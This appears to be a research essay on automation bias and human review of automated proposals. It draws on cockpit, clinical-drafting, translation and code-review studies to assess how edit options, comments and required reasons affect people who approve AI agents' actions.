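Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues studied automation bias in cockpits. They distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automated aid doesn't alert them to it, from commission errors, in which people follow the aid without checking other information or even though that information contradicts it. Approving a harmful request resembles a commission error.

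*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka's team told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid missed 6 and gave a wrong directive for another 6.

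Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong directives (65%). Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

This result weakens the argument that people approve wrong proposals because rejecting them takes effort or interrupts work. When the aid falsely announced that a gauge had entered the red zone, the correct response was to press nothing, which took less effort than obeying and didn't interrupt any work. The contrary evidence was on the same screen, and the students knew that it was reliable. They still obeyed about two times in three, so people can follow a wrong proposal even when rejecting it is easier.

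The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so a belief that it was almost perfect doesn't explain their complacency either. Errors were more closely linked to feeling that the aid had taken over part of the job. Students who felt that it let them hand off responsibility, or that following it made them more accurate, made more commission errors, with correlations of about 0.6 for both beliefs.

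Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid changed the kind of mistakes they made, and a designer who looked only at total accuracy would have missed the increase in errors on the events where the aid failed.

Experience didn't protect professional pilots from these errors. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft on flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which the cockpit display showed pilots a false engine fire message during simulated flights. Although the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available, virtually all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards,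 the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

They knew the right policy but didn't apply it. A company that surveys users about how they would check an agent's commands may therefore learn little about what those users actually do. An engine fire is a special case, though, because hesitating over a real one can be fatal, whereas most approval requests can wait.

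### Attempts to make people verify

A second experiment in Skitka's report tried several remedies. Of its 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with the second member of each pair helping to monitor the aid. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive. The crews' training also varied. Some learned that they could verify the aid's directives, others that they must, and others that people tend to over-rely on such aids and make these two kinds of error. This last group also had to verify every directive.

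On average, participants followed 3.25 of 6 wrong directives. Neither the word "Verify" nor a second person made a difference. Ordering participants to verify had no reliable effect, but training them about the errors did help. The trained group followed 2.59 wrong directives (43%), compared with 3.31 for those told only that they must verify and 3.84 for those told that they could. The training did not reduce omission errors.

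Adding "Verify" to a directive is like adding "Please review carefully" to a permission prompt. Because it appears beside right and wrong proposals alike, it doesn't show people which ones deserve attention, and they can learn to ignore it as they do other things that never change.

Skitka then asked whether people look at the contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look. In three further studies, participants read scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant in which a computer and a set of gauges gave conflicting recommendations, and were told how reliable each was. When participants had both recommendations in front of them, they no longer preferred the computer. In the nuclear scenario, the average choice was 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer).

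Skitka concludes that people on the simulator made commission errors because they stopped looking too soon, not because they thought the gauges less trustworthy. The scenarios were hypothetical and involved no competing task, so they may make people's judgment look better than it is. They still suggest that a reviewer who has seen the contrary evidence will usually use it.

Participants in the scenarios also tended to follow a source that recommended acting over one that recommended doing nothing, particularly when inaction carried a serious risk. Agents almost always ask for permission to do something, so if this preference for action extends to approval requests, it would make reviewers more likely to approve them, though no experiment has tested that with agents.

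### Checklists that complete themselves

Aviation checklists are a form of confirmation prompt, and computers can now fill in part of them. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) compared three kinds in a flight simulator: a paper checklist, an electronic one that required the crew to acknowledge each completed item on a screen, and an electronic one that marked completed items automatically and needed no acknowledgement. Twelve airline crews flew a routine trip of four short flights, and the results suggested that the fully automatic version may have a drawback.

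Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic checklists*, identify a possible drawback, which is that crews who rely on the checklist's report of the aircraft's state gather less information from the aircraft itself. Working from memory had a similar effect, so the cause is anything that makes the procedure more automatic, not electronics as such.

Aviation Today cites a separate experiment of this type in which 25% of the pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of the crews with automatic sensing. If these were the same twelve crews, divided evenly among the three checklists, those figures represent one crew out of four and three out of four. Those numbers suggest a danger but are far too small to estimate its size.

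A traditional checklist does not guarantee a real check either. In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, Berman and Dismukes (2010) drew on observations of airline crews and found checklists and monitoring less effective than people generally assume. They open with a pilot preparing an aircraft, who gives a panel of six switches and two rotary selectors the usual quick glance and decides they look good before calling for the checklist.

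Coding agents can create the same dependence. When an agent reports that all tests pass and asks for permission to publish the code, the reviewer can read the report or run the tests, but only running the tests gives information that doesn't come through the agent.

### From pilots to reviewers of agents

Time pressure probably affects developers as it did pilots. Pilots missed more conflicts when they were in a hurry, and developers answer prompts in the middle of work they want to finish. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. People who write one piece of code while an agent works on another are in that position. The review also found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't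 overcome it.

Users of AI agents can make a similar kind of omission error. If an agent asks about only some of its actions, its user may come to treat the prompts as the only sign of trouble and stop watching what the agent does between them, as the students stopped watching gauges that the aid was supposed to announce.

Reviewing an agent's actions differs from flying in other ways. Pilots train for years on one type of aircraft and know what a normal descent looks like, while someone using an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language may not know what a normal command looks like. Pilots also have instruments that work independently of the automation's recommendation, and on Skitka's simulator these were always correct and in view. A reviewer of an agent often has to open another program to find comparable evidence, so checking is harder than it was for the people in these experiments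 who failed to check.

Pilots also get few requests. Those in Olson and Sarter's study flew only eight descents and still consented to actions they should have stopped, so their failures can't be due to the kind of fatigue that builds up over 50 permission prompts. Since 83% of Anthropic's testers also approved a dangerous command early in the session, repetition seems to worsen poor review but not to be its main cause.

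Airliners have two pilots, while most approval requests go to one person. That difference may matter less than it seems, since the pairs in Skitka's experiment followed as many wrong directives as students working alone. Skitka also reports automation bias among professional two-person crews in a companion simulation, though it had no solo pilots for comparison. Sharing a task can make each person feel less responsible for it, so a company that adds a second approver for an agent's riskiest actions would need to test whether two approvers catch more bad actions than one.

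## Editing the proposed action

The pilots, students and testers in those experiments could mostly either go along with the automation or stop it. An edit option also lets reviewers repair the proposal. Reviewers can also edit an agent's plan before it starts, and developers can train models on people's edits, but the usual argument for the option is that it makes people better reviewers. That argument has four parts, each with an objection.

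| Claim for an edit option | Objection |
|---|---|
| People who can change a proposal read it more closely | The values already filled in anchor them, so they read to confirm |
| They use the option when something is wrong | They change the wording and miss errors of substance |
| Fixing one fault leads them to others | Something the agent left out gives them nothing to fix |
| They no longer have to choose between accepting a flaw and stopping the work | Being able to change a proposal makes people readier to accept it |

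If the claims are right, the shop manager in the refund example catches both errors. The manager gets the 40 emails in a form and reads through them, because they will go out in the shop's name. The $480 refund looks high, so the manager opens the order record and changes the amount to $48. With the records already open, the manager looks up a few more customers, finds the one who returned nothing, and quickly deletes that row. The other 39 emails go out on time.

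If the objections are right, the same form leads the manager to miss the agent's mistakes. The $480 looks like any figure from the shop's own records and is a plausible price for a coat, so the manager leaves it alone and rewrites the stiff greeting. Suppose the agent also overlooked a customer who is owed money. That customer has no row, and reading the other rows carefully won't reveal the omission. After ten minutes on the greeting, the manager feels that the emails are their own work and sends all 40 with the $480 uncorrected.

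The claim about avoiding a bad choice is true almost by definition, at least for a reviewer who has already found the fault. The other claims are about behaviour, and nobody seems to have tested them on agents' actions. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people who edit text that software has drafted.

### Planted errors in replies to patients

The closest case that researchers have studied is doctors replying to patients' messages. AI software reads the message and drafts a reply, and the doctor either starts from the draft or writes a new reply. As with an approval request, the AI proposes something, a person is responsible for it, and someone else may act on the result.

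In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025), 20 practising primary care physicians worked through a simulated inbox in which four of the AI-drafted replies contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one physician addressed all four. The physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

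If physicians sent about 40% of the faulty drafts unedited and missed about two thirds of the errors, then in roughly a quarter of cases they edited the draft but left the error in. The option to edit therefore didn't ensure that physicians changed a faulty draft, or that they corrected the error when they did.

The simulation by Biro's team shows that an edit option isn't enough to produce careful review. It doesn't show whether the option helps, because it had no comparison group of physicians who could only send or discard a draft.

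Real drafts can contain dangerous errors too. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* describes a study in which 58% of GPT-4's draft replies were acceptable without editing and 7% were unsafe if left unedited. If doctors used every draft and missed two thirds of the unsafe ones, nearly 5 in 100 patients would get an unsafe reply. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models probably make fewer of these errors.

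### What doctors do with drafts in daily work

Clinicians don't use most AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. When a draft was available, the average clinician started from it 20% of the time. The rate was 11% for primary care nurses and 44% for primary care pharmacists. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, list similar rates from other hospitals, including 12% in a deployment with more than 21,000 drafts and 17.5% in a smaller one.

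This rate is far below the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, probably in part because refusing leaves Claude Code users with a harder task. A doctor who ignores a draft can type a reply in about a minute, but a user who rejects an agent's command still needs the work done and may not know how to do it. Some doctors may also have ignored the feature altogether, so the low rate doesn't show that they read the drafts and judged them poor.

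Doctors edit most of the drafts they use. In the deployment with 17.5% use, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If both figures are shares of all drafts, about one in seven used drafts went out nearly unchanged, a far smaller share than in Biro's simulation. The difference may arise because doctors at work choose which drafts to start from and are accountable to real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports the same pattern in live pilots, where clinicians used few drafts and nearly always needed to edit them.

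It is harder to tell whether doctors read more closely. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 physicians who volunteered to receive AI drafts with 70 colleagues who did not get them. The researchers gave about half the volunteers the drafts three weeks later than the rest, so they could separate the effect of the drafts from changes over time. Across 10,679 replies, the drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%, but did not reliably change writing time.

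These physicians had more to read, so their extra reading time is weaker support than it seems for the claim that people who can edit read closely. In the group that got drafts first, the median time spent reading rose from 26 seconds to 31. One draft the researchers reproduce has 103 words, which would take about 26 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. Five more seconds is not enough to read a draft that long, but the median includes messages that had no draft, and a physician who clicked "Start with Draft" could read the rest of the draft during what was recorded as writing time.

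Garcia's team found no change in reading or writing time, but the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after reported a lighter mental load, down from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. Drafts may make the work feel easier by removing the effort of composing a reply. Neither field study counted errors in the messages that were sent, so we don't know whether checking got better, got worse or stayed the same.

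In a survey reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who drafted documents with AI said they verified 70% of the content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less completely, and those who had seen errors checked more. According to the paper, partial checking could be sensible, because an experienced user may concentrate on the passages most likely to be wrong.

An edit option can also create a misleading record. The software that Tai-Seale and colleagues studied added, by default, a statement that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message. A patient who received an unedited draft would have read the same statement.

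### Whether edits reach the substance

Doctors sometimes keep part of an AI-drafted message but replace its advice. In one of Tai-Seale and colleagues' examples, a patient had elbow pain, and the AI draft raised the possibility of an x-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept only the draft's first sentence and wrote that an x-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury, so an examination should come first. In another example, the draft offered to prescribe a different dose of a medicine. The physician kept the pleasantries but replaced the offer with a question about the high dose and its side effects. That edit stopped a proposed action and kept the rest of the message, which is what advocates of an edit option hope for.

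A larger study supports this. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined notes drafted by software that listens to a consultation. It compared the drafts with the final versions for 200 patients and sorted 713 edits by what had changed. Of these edits, 40% involved tests, procedures and orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, while 12% involved changes of terminology and 7% changes of style. In one case, a clinician corrected "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg.

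This is good evidence that people with an edit button do more than polish the prose. It is less informative about how many errors they miss, because the researchers sampled only edited notes and didn't check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct. The choice of categories may also have raised the share of edits that counted as substantive, since seven of the eleven concerned clinical content and none covered plain rewording.

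The finding is compatible with the missed errors in Biro's simulation, because a physician can correct a dose and still overlook a wrong diagnosis in the next line.

Reviewers can also make a correct proposal worse by editing it, just as they can falsely reject one. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study in which AI and people extracted the same quality measures from hospital records. Human error caused nearly half of the discrepancies between them. In the refund example, a manager who misreads an order record might change a correct $120 refund to $12.

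### Who corrected the dictated notes

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes clinical notes, states that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This seems to show that review by editing works very well, but the paper does not mention that two groups of people did the reviewing, one after the other.

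The numbers come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). Physicians at two American health systems dictated 217 notes, and software transcribed the recordings. Professional transcriptionists then edited the text, and the physicians reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

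| Version of the note | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 8,161 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| Signed by the physician | 328 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The transcriptionists removed 94% of all errors and 91% of the clinically significant ones. The physicians then removed 29% of the remaining errors, including about half of the clinically significant ones. This comparison disadvantages the physicians, because the transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors. Even so, most of the improvement came from people whose whole job was to correct the text and who worked with the recording.

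The physicians had a different advantage, since they had dictated the notes themselves, but half of them took about a day or longer to sign a note after it came back. Where a recording was unintelligible, transcriptionists typed a row of question marks for the physician to replace. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. The gaps were already marked, so these physicians either had not read the note or had not bothered to finish it. Zhou and colleagues cite pressure on clinicians' time.

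The transcriptionists and the signing physicians could all change every word, so the edit option can't explain the difference between the two groups. In the online shop, an employee with the returns ledger open and an hour set aside to compare it with the list would be in the transcriptionist's position, while a manager who gets the same list between two meetings would be in the physician's.

### Things the draft leaves out

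O'Kane and colleagues warn that omissions are particularly hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. They report that AI-written notes omitted content from 3.45% of the sentences in consultation transcripts, while 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained invented content. But 44% of the inventions were classed as major harm, compared with 17% of the omissions.

The dictation data partly support this. Of the errors that the transcriptionists left, physicians corrected 42% of wrong words, 24% of missing words and only 18% of extra words. Because they corrected extra words least often, the difficulty of noticing an absence can't be the whole explanation. A wrong word often makes a sentence read strangely, whereas a sentence with an extra or missing word may still make sense.

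A missing fact is probably harder to notice than a missing word. Clinicians do add facts, and 556 of the 1,804 word-level changes in the notes that Guo and colleagues studied were insertions. But those clinicians had been in the room with the patient and could compare the draft with their memory, which someone reviewing an agent's action often can't do. A button for adding a row doesn't prompt the shop manager to check the returns ledger for a missing customer.

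### How strongly a suggestion pulls

An experiment with mammograms suggests how far a wrong starting value can move an expert's judgment. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

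| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists gave their own ratings and could see the image, so they had the means and the evidence to correct a wrong suggestion. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists' unaided accuracy presumably lay between the two columns, so part of each gap reflects help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones.

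Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, found no such harm when radiologists edited whole reports. Three readers wrote reports on 20 chest scans, starting either from an AI draft or from the usual template. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors. Starting from a draft cut the median time from 573 seconds to 435. Reports that started from a draft also had fewer clinically significant errors (0.27 per report, compared with 0.38), but this difference could be due to chance.

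That result is too weak to outweigh the mammogram findings. With three readers, the study could have missed a substantial increase in errors, and it doesn't report what share of the planted errors the readers caught. The usual template is also a kind of draft, since it describes a patient with nothing wrong and the radiologist changes it as needed. Four of the study's seven authors work part-time for a radiology AI company. The study does suggest that an editable draft can save time without an obvious loss of accuracy when the reviewer has to examine the scan anyway.

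A draft can influence a reviewer even when it contains no errors. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiation oncologists answered 100 invented patient messages. The AI drafts were longer than the replies the doctors wrote alone. Replies written with the drafts were also longer, and they were more consistent with one another. Reviewers who are given an agent's proposed action to edit will probably return something close to it, which helps only when the proposal was nearly right.

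### Correcting machine translation

Translators have edited machine drafts for decades, a job they call post-editing. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared several translation systems and two groups of editors. Professional translators generally produced poorer final texts when the machine draft was poorer, but specialists in language technology produced good final texts even from the weakest system's drafts.

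Anchoring could explain the translators' results, but so could editors catching the same share of errors in every draft. An editor who catches 80% of errors leaves ten in a draft that had 50 and two in a draft that had ten. Either way, the specialists' results show that a poor draft doesn't necessarily make the person editing it perform worse.

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors, such as a negated statement or a changed number, to measure what editors missed. The 24 translators in the main task worked from English into Italian or Dutch and could edit freely. Some saw highlights on passages that might be wrong, and others saw plain text. Those with highlights corrected 16–20% more of the planted errors.

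Every translator had the same edit option, so the improvement came from showing them where to look. The amount they edited was a poor measure of that improvement. With highlights, translators into Italian changed more than twice as much text as those without, while translators into Dutch changed a third less. Whether a passage was left unedited also depended heavily on the individual translator. With only three translators for each kind of highlight in each language, individual habits could account for some of these differences.

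Most of the translators nevertheless said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and some called the highlights a distraction.

### Why the chance to adjust raises acceptance

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than they are. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether giving people a little control over an algorithm's forecasts would reduce it. Participants made forecasts, such as how well students would score on a test, and earned more for accuracy. They could rely on their own judgment or on a statistical model. If they chose the model, some had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits.

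Participants were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust it. How much they could adjust it hardly mattered, so they seem to have wanted some control rather than a particular amount. Those who could adjust it were more satisfied with the process, and they forecast better because they used the model more. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022) repeated the test in *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process* and confirmed that being able to change an algorithm's output reduces people's aversion to using it. Letting people influence the algorithm's input had only a limited effect.

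This finding concerns acceptance, which was the right goal in those experiments because the model was better than the participants on average. The experiments did not test whether people would notice a badly wrong forecast, and a participant who could move a forecast by only a few points could not have corrected a large error anyway. They therefore show that control makes people willing to rely on a system, but not that it makes them watch the system closely. Being willing to rely on it may make them less watchful.

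In signal detection terms, an edit option could raise the criterion, making reviewers less ready to refuse, without changing their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell bad actions from good ones. Suppose a reviewer feels uneasy about a command that would delete old customer files. If the only options are yes and no, the reviewer might refuse. With an edit field, the reviewer might exclude one folder, feel that the problem is solved and approve the rest. If the agent should not have been deleting customer files at all, the edit option has led the reviewer to approve a deletion they would probably have rejected.

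Evidence from research on business forecasting is mixed. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that people who can choose and configure a forecasting model are more satisfied and make fewer adjustments to its results. Fewer adjustments are better if most adjustments do harm, but a person supervising an agent still needs to make the ones that matter. The paper also cites managers who identified and corrected poor statistical forecasts, and notes that people are often good at avoiding the worst option even when they don't pick the best. That ability would be useful in a reviewer if the worst proposals look bad on the screen.

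Editing lets a reviewer fix a flaw instead of accepting it or stopping the work, but it also takes effort, so a reviewer who is short of time may still let a small flaw through. In simulations that O´Kane and colleagues review, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how errors and unnecessary details in draft messages to patients also give physicians more to edit.

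### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment appears to have compared reviewers who could edit an agent's proposed actions with reviewers who could only approve or deny them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies the approval options in existing products, from allow-or-deny to approve, edit or reject, but doesn't measure how well people review with each. Hossain and colleagues measured how well people reviewed across 960 decisions, but their participants could only approve or deny.

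The experiment would be fairly simple to run. Two groups of reviewers would see the same proposals with every value on the screen, but only one group could edit the values. The researchers would then check what ran and count the planted errors that remained and the correct values that reviewers had made wrong. If reviewers who couldn't edit caught about one third of the planted errors, the researchers would need roughly 130 planted errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to one half with editing, and more if each person reviewed several.

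The kinds of errors planted would matter as much as their number. Wrong amounts favour an edit option, because the reviewer can simply correct them. A fair test would also include proposals with something missing, and actions the reviewer should refuse outright because no edit would make them acceptable, such as deleting a live database.

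## Comments and written reasons

A reviewer who can't fix a proposal, or isn't sure that anything is wrong with it, can still comment on it. The interface may offer an optional comment box, require a reason with each answer, or show the reason to other people.

To write a comment, a reviewer has to put a doubt into words. If the shop manager in the refund example starts typing "this refund looks high because", they have to open the order record to finish the sentence. A manager with no doubts has nothing to type, so an optional comment box mostly helps reviewers who are already examining the action.

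Requiring reviewers to write a reason adds effort, but it improves review only if checking the agent's action is the easiest way to fill in the box. A hurried reviewer will type "ok" without checking if that is accepted.

Reviewers who know that others will read their reasons also know they may be judged on them. A manager who knows that the shop's accountant will see the note "checked against the order records" has a motive to check the records, or at least not to write the note without checking.

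The effect of requiring a reason also depends on which answer requires it. If reviewers must write a sentence to approve but not to reject, they should reject more, and the reverse rule should make them approve more. Either rule could shift their criterion without changing their sensitivity. The ICO recommends keeping a record of overrides. If a company created that record by having reviewers fill in a form for each override, they could avoid the paperwork by agreeing with the AI.

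### Comments in code review

Programmers have long experience with optional comments. On GitHub, a website where teams store and change code, a programmer who wants to alter a project opens a pull request, which shows the old and new versions of each changed line. Reviewers can comment on any line, and the author can reply underneath. Reviewers can also propose replacement text, called a suggested change, which the author can accept with a click. A reviewer finishes by approving the pull request, requesting changes or just leaving the comments. Many reviewers who approve write only "LGTM", short for "looks good to me".

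Code reviewers therefore have most of the options that approve-or-reject prompts lack. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) examines how reviewers at Microsoft use these options. It draws on observations of 17 developers, a survey of 873 programmers and 570 review comments sorted by topic. The programmers most often ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing (44%). Yet only 78 comments (14%) concerned defects, mostly simple logic errors. Another 165 (29%) concerned improvements such as removing unused code or making code easier to read.

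These figures don't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many defects the code contained. The sample also left out silent approvals, because it came only from discussions with at least two comments. In the interviews, developers said that remarks about formatting are easy to write and that some reviewers make them to avoid the work of a proper review. One senior developer had seen colleagues comment on formatting while missing security problems.

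The main obstacle was understanding the change. In the survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that people who know the files give different feedback, which respondents described as deeper and more likely to find subtle defects. Questions and answers about a change's purpose were the second most common type of comment. An optional comment can therefore help a reviewer who doesn't yet understand the proposal, if the author answers before the reviewer has to decide, but an agent's answer comes from the system under review.

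Google requires a review for every change to its main codebase. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) analysed logs of about 9 million of these changes. Most had one reviewer and no comment beyond the approval. When the researchers surveyed 44 developers about the review of a recent change, only 2 said that the comments had revealed a bug, although all 44 considered code review at Google valuable. An early employee told the researchers that Google introduced review to make programmers write code that others could understand.

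Reviewers at Google who approve a change without commenting may still have read it. The median developer reviewed 4 changes a week, and developers spent a median of 2.6 hours a week reviewing. This suggests roughly 40 minutes per change, although dividing one median by another is imprecise. A reviewer who spends that long on the median change, which had 24 modified lines, has probably read it even if they leave no comments.

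Reviewers also wrote more than twice as many comments per change for developers in their first year at Google as for longer-serving colleagues. Sadowski and colleagues think reviewers need to ask fewer questions as they get to know the code. Experienced authors may also make fewer mistakes, or reviewers may look less closely at the work of people they trust. If comments on an agent's work become rarer over time, the same explanations will be hard to tell apart.

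### How one comment steers the next reviewer

In most code-review tools, later reviewers can see earlier reviewers' comments. *Primers or Reminders* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether this helps or distracts them. Each of 85 developers reviewed one of two code changes, and about half saw an existing comment that pointed out a bug. The code also contained another bug of the same type and one of a different type.

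The comment on the first code change pointed out that a missing value could crash the program, a problem reviewers rarely check for. The comment on the second pointed out a mistake in handling an unusual case, which reviewers normally look for.

| Bug still to find | Saw the comment | Saw no comment |
|---|---|---|
| First change: another missing value | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change: unusual case | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
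| Second change: another unusual case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change: missing value | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment about a missing value made reviewers much more likely to find the second one. None of the other differences was statistically reliable. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of errors they would otherwise overlook, without distracting them from other errors. The evidence that comments work as reminders is strong, but the evidence that they don't distract is weaker, because 38 people are too few to show whether the fall from 82% to 67% was real or due to chance.

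The researchers also excluded people who skipped or skimmed the code and kept 85 of the 243 who opened the experiment. The result therefore applies to people who were already making some effort.

A reminder of this kind could be useful on an approval screen. A note such as "check that every customer on the list returned something" might help the manager find the stray recipient. It names a particular error, unlike the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment.

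### How people review agents' pull requests

Coding agents now open pull requests, so reviewers can comment on an agent's work, request changes or suggest replacement code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI, and 16% had some visible human participation.

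A person may have carefully read some of the 61%. The researchers could not distinguish a silent approval from no review, so they counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed. A comment has the advantage of leaving evidence that someone responded to the content, whether or not writing it affects the reviewer's attention.

Agent authorship doesn't seem to explain the low rate of human participation. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, humans visibly took part in 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. The content of their comments differed more, with instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failed style check, making up about 26% of human comments on agents' work and 1.6% on people's work. A reviewer may give an instruction after reading the code carefully or after seeing a warning on the screen. Even the comments the researchers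 classed as human review included "lgtm" and "thanks", so a count of comments can overstate how much checking took place.

Other studies also find a lot of review activity on AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those from people, yet projects merged the agents' work faster. Reviewers may have been more careful with the agents' code, found more problems in it, or needed more messages to tell an agent what to do. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that this research reveals little about how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes.

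Comments are also less useful when they don't lead to a correction. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) compared outcomes across 3,109 pull requests. Projects merged 45% of those that only AI had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. The paper attributes the gap to noisy AI comments that give programmers little to act on, but people may also have chosen to review pull requests they already wanted to merge.

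Suggested changes are easier to act on. Duma and colleagues cite a study of more than 22,000 AI-written review comments on GitHub, in which comments with concrete code were more likely to lead to a change. This finding is about how code authors respond, and it doesn't show whether human reviewers examine code more closely when they write out a replacement. Writing one does at least require them to work out what the line should do.

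### Requiring a reason for a prescription

The best evidence on requiring reasons comes from research on antibiotic prescribing. Doctors sometimes prescribe antibiotics for colds and bronchitis, though the drugs usually don't help. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the plan for a large trial, argues that education will have a limited effect if doctors already know the guidelines.

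Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) reported the results in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. The trial covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices and lasted 18 months. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes its three interventions, which the researchers assigned at random, alone or together:

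- Suggested alternatives: the ordering software proposed treatments other than antibiotics.
- Accountable justification: the software asked the clinician to write a reason for the antibiotic, which then appeared in the patient's record.
- Peer comparison: clinicians received a monthly email comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers.

Inappropriate prescribing fell by 18 percentage points with accountable justification, which required clinicians to give a reason, and by 11 points in the control group. Clinicians in the control group had also received education about the guidelines and knew they were in a study, so the required reason accounts for about 7 points of the fall. Inappropriate prescribing also fell more with peer comparison than in the control group, but it did not reliably fall more with suggested alternatives.

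The three results together give a hint about why prescribing changed. Suggested alternatives changed the ordering screen without asking clinicians to explain anything, so changing the screen doesn't seem to be enough. Peer comparison required no writing, so clinicians' concern about how they compare with others can change prescribing without the effort of composing a reason. Accountable justification required clinicians to write a reason that others might read, and the trial can't show how much the effort and the prospect of a reader each contributed.

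The researchers then removed the interventions and followed the clinicians for another year.

| Intervention | Inappropriate prescribing when it ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Once the prompts were removed, the gap between accountable justification and the control shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically reliable. Only peer comparison still had a reliable advantage when the researchers adjusted for practices that had received several interventions. They suggest that clinicians quickly noticed the prompts were gone, and that peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image. Writing reasons for 18 months evidently didn't create a lasting habit, so a company that relies on a reason box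 should expect it to work only while it is there.

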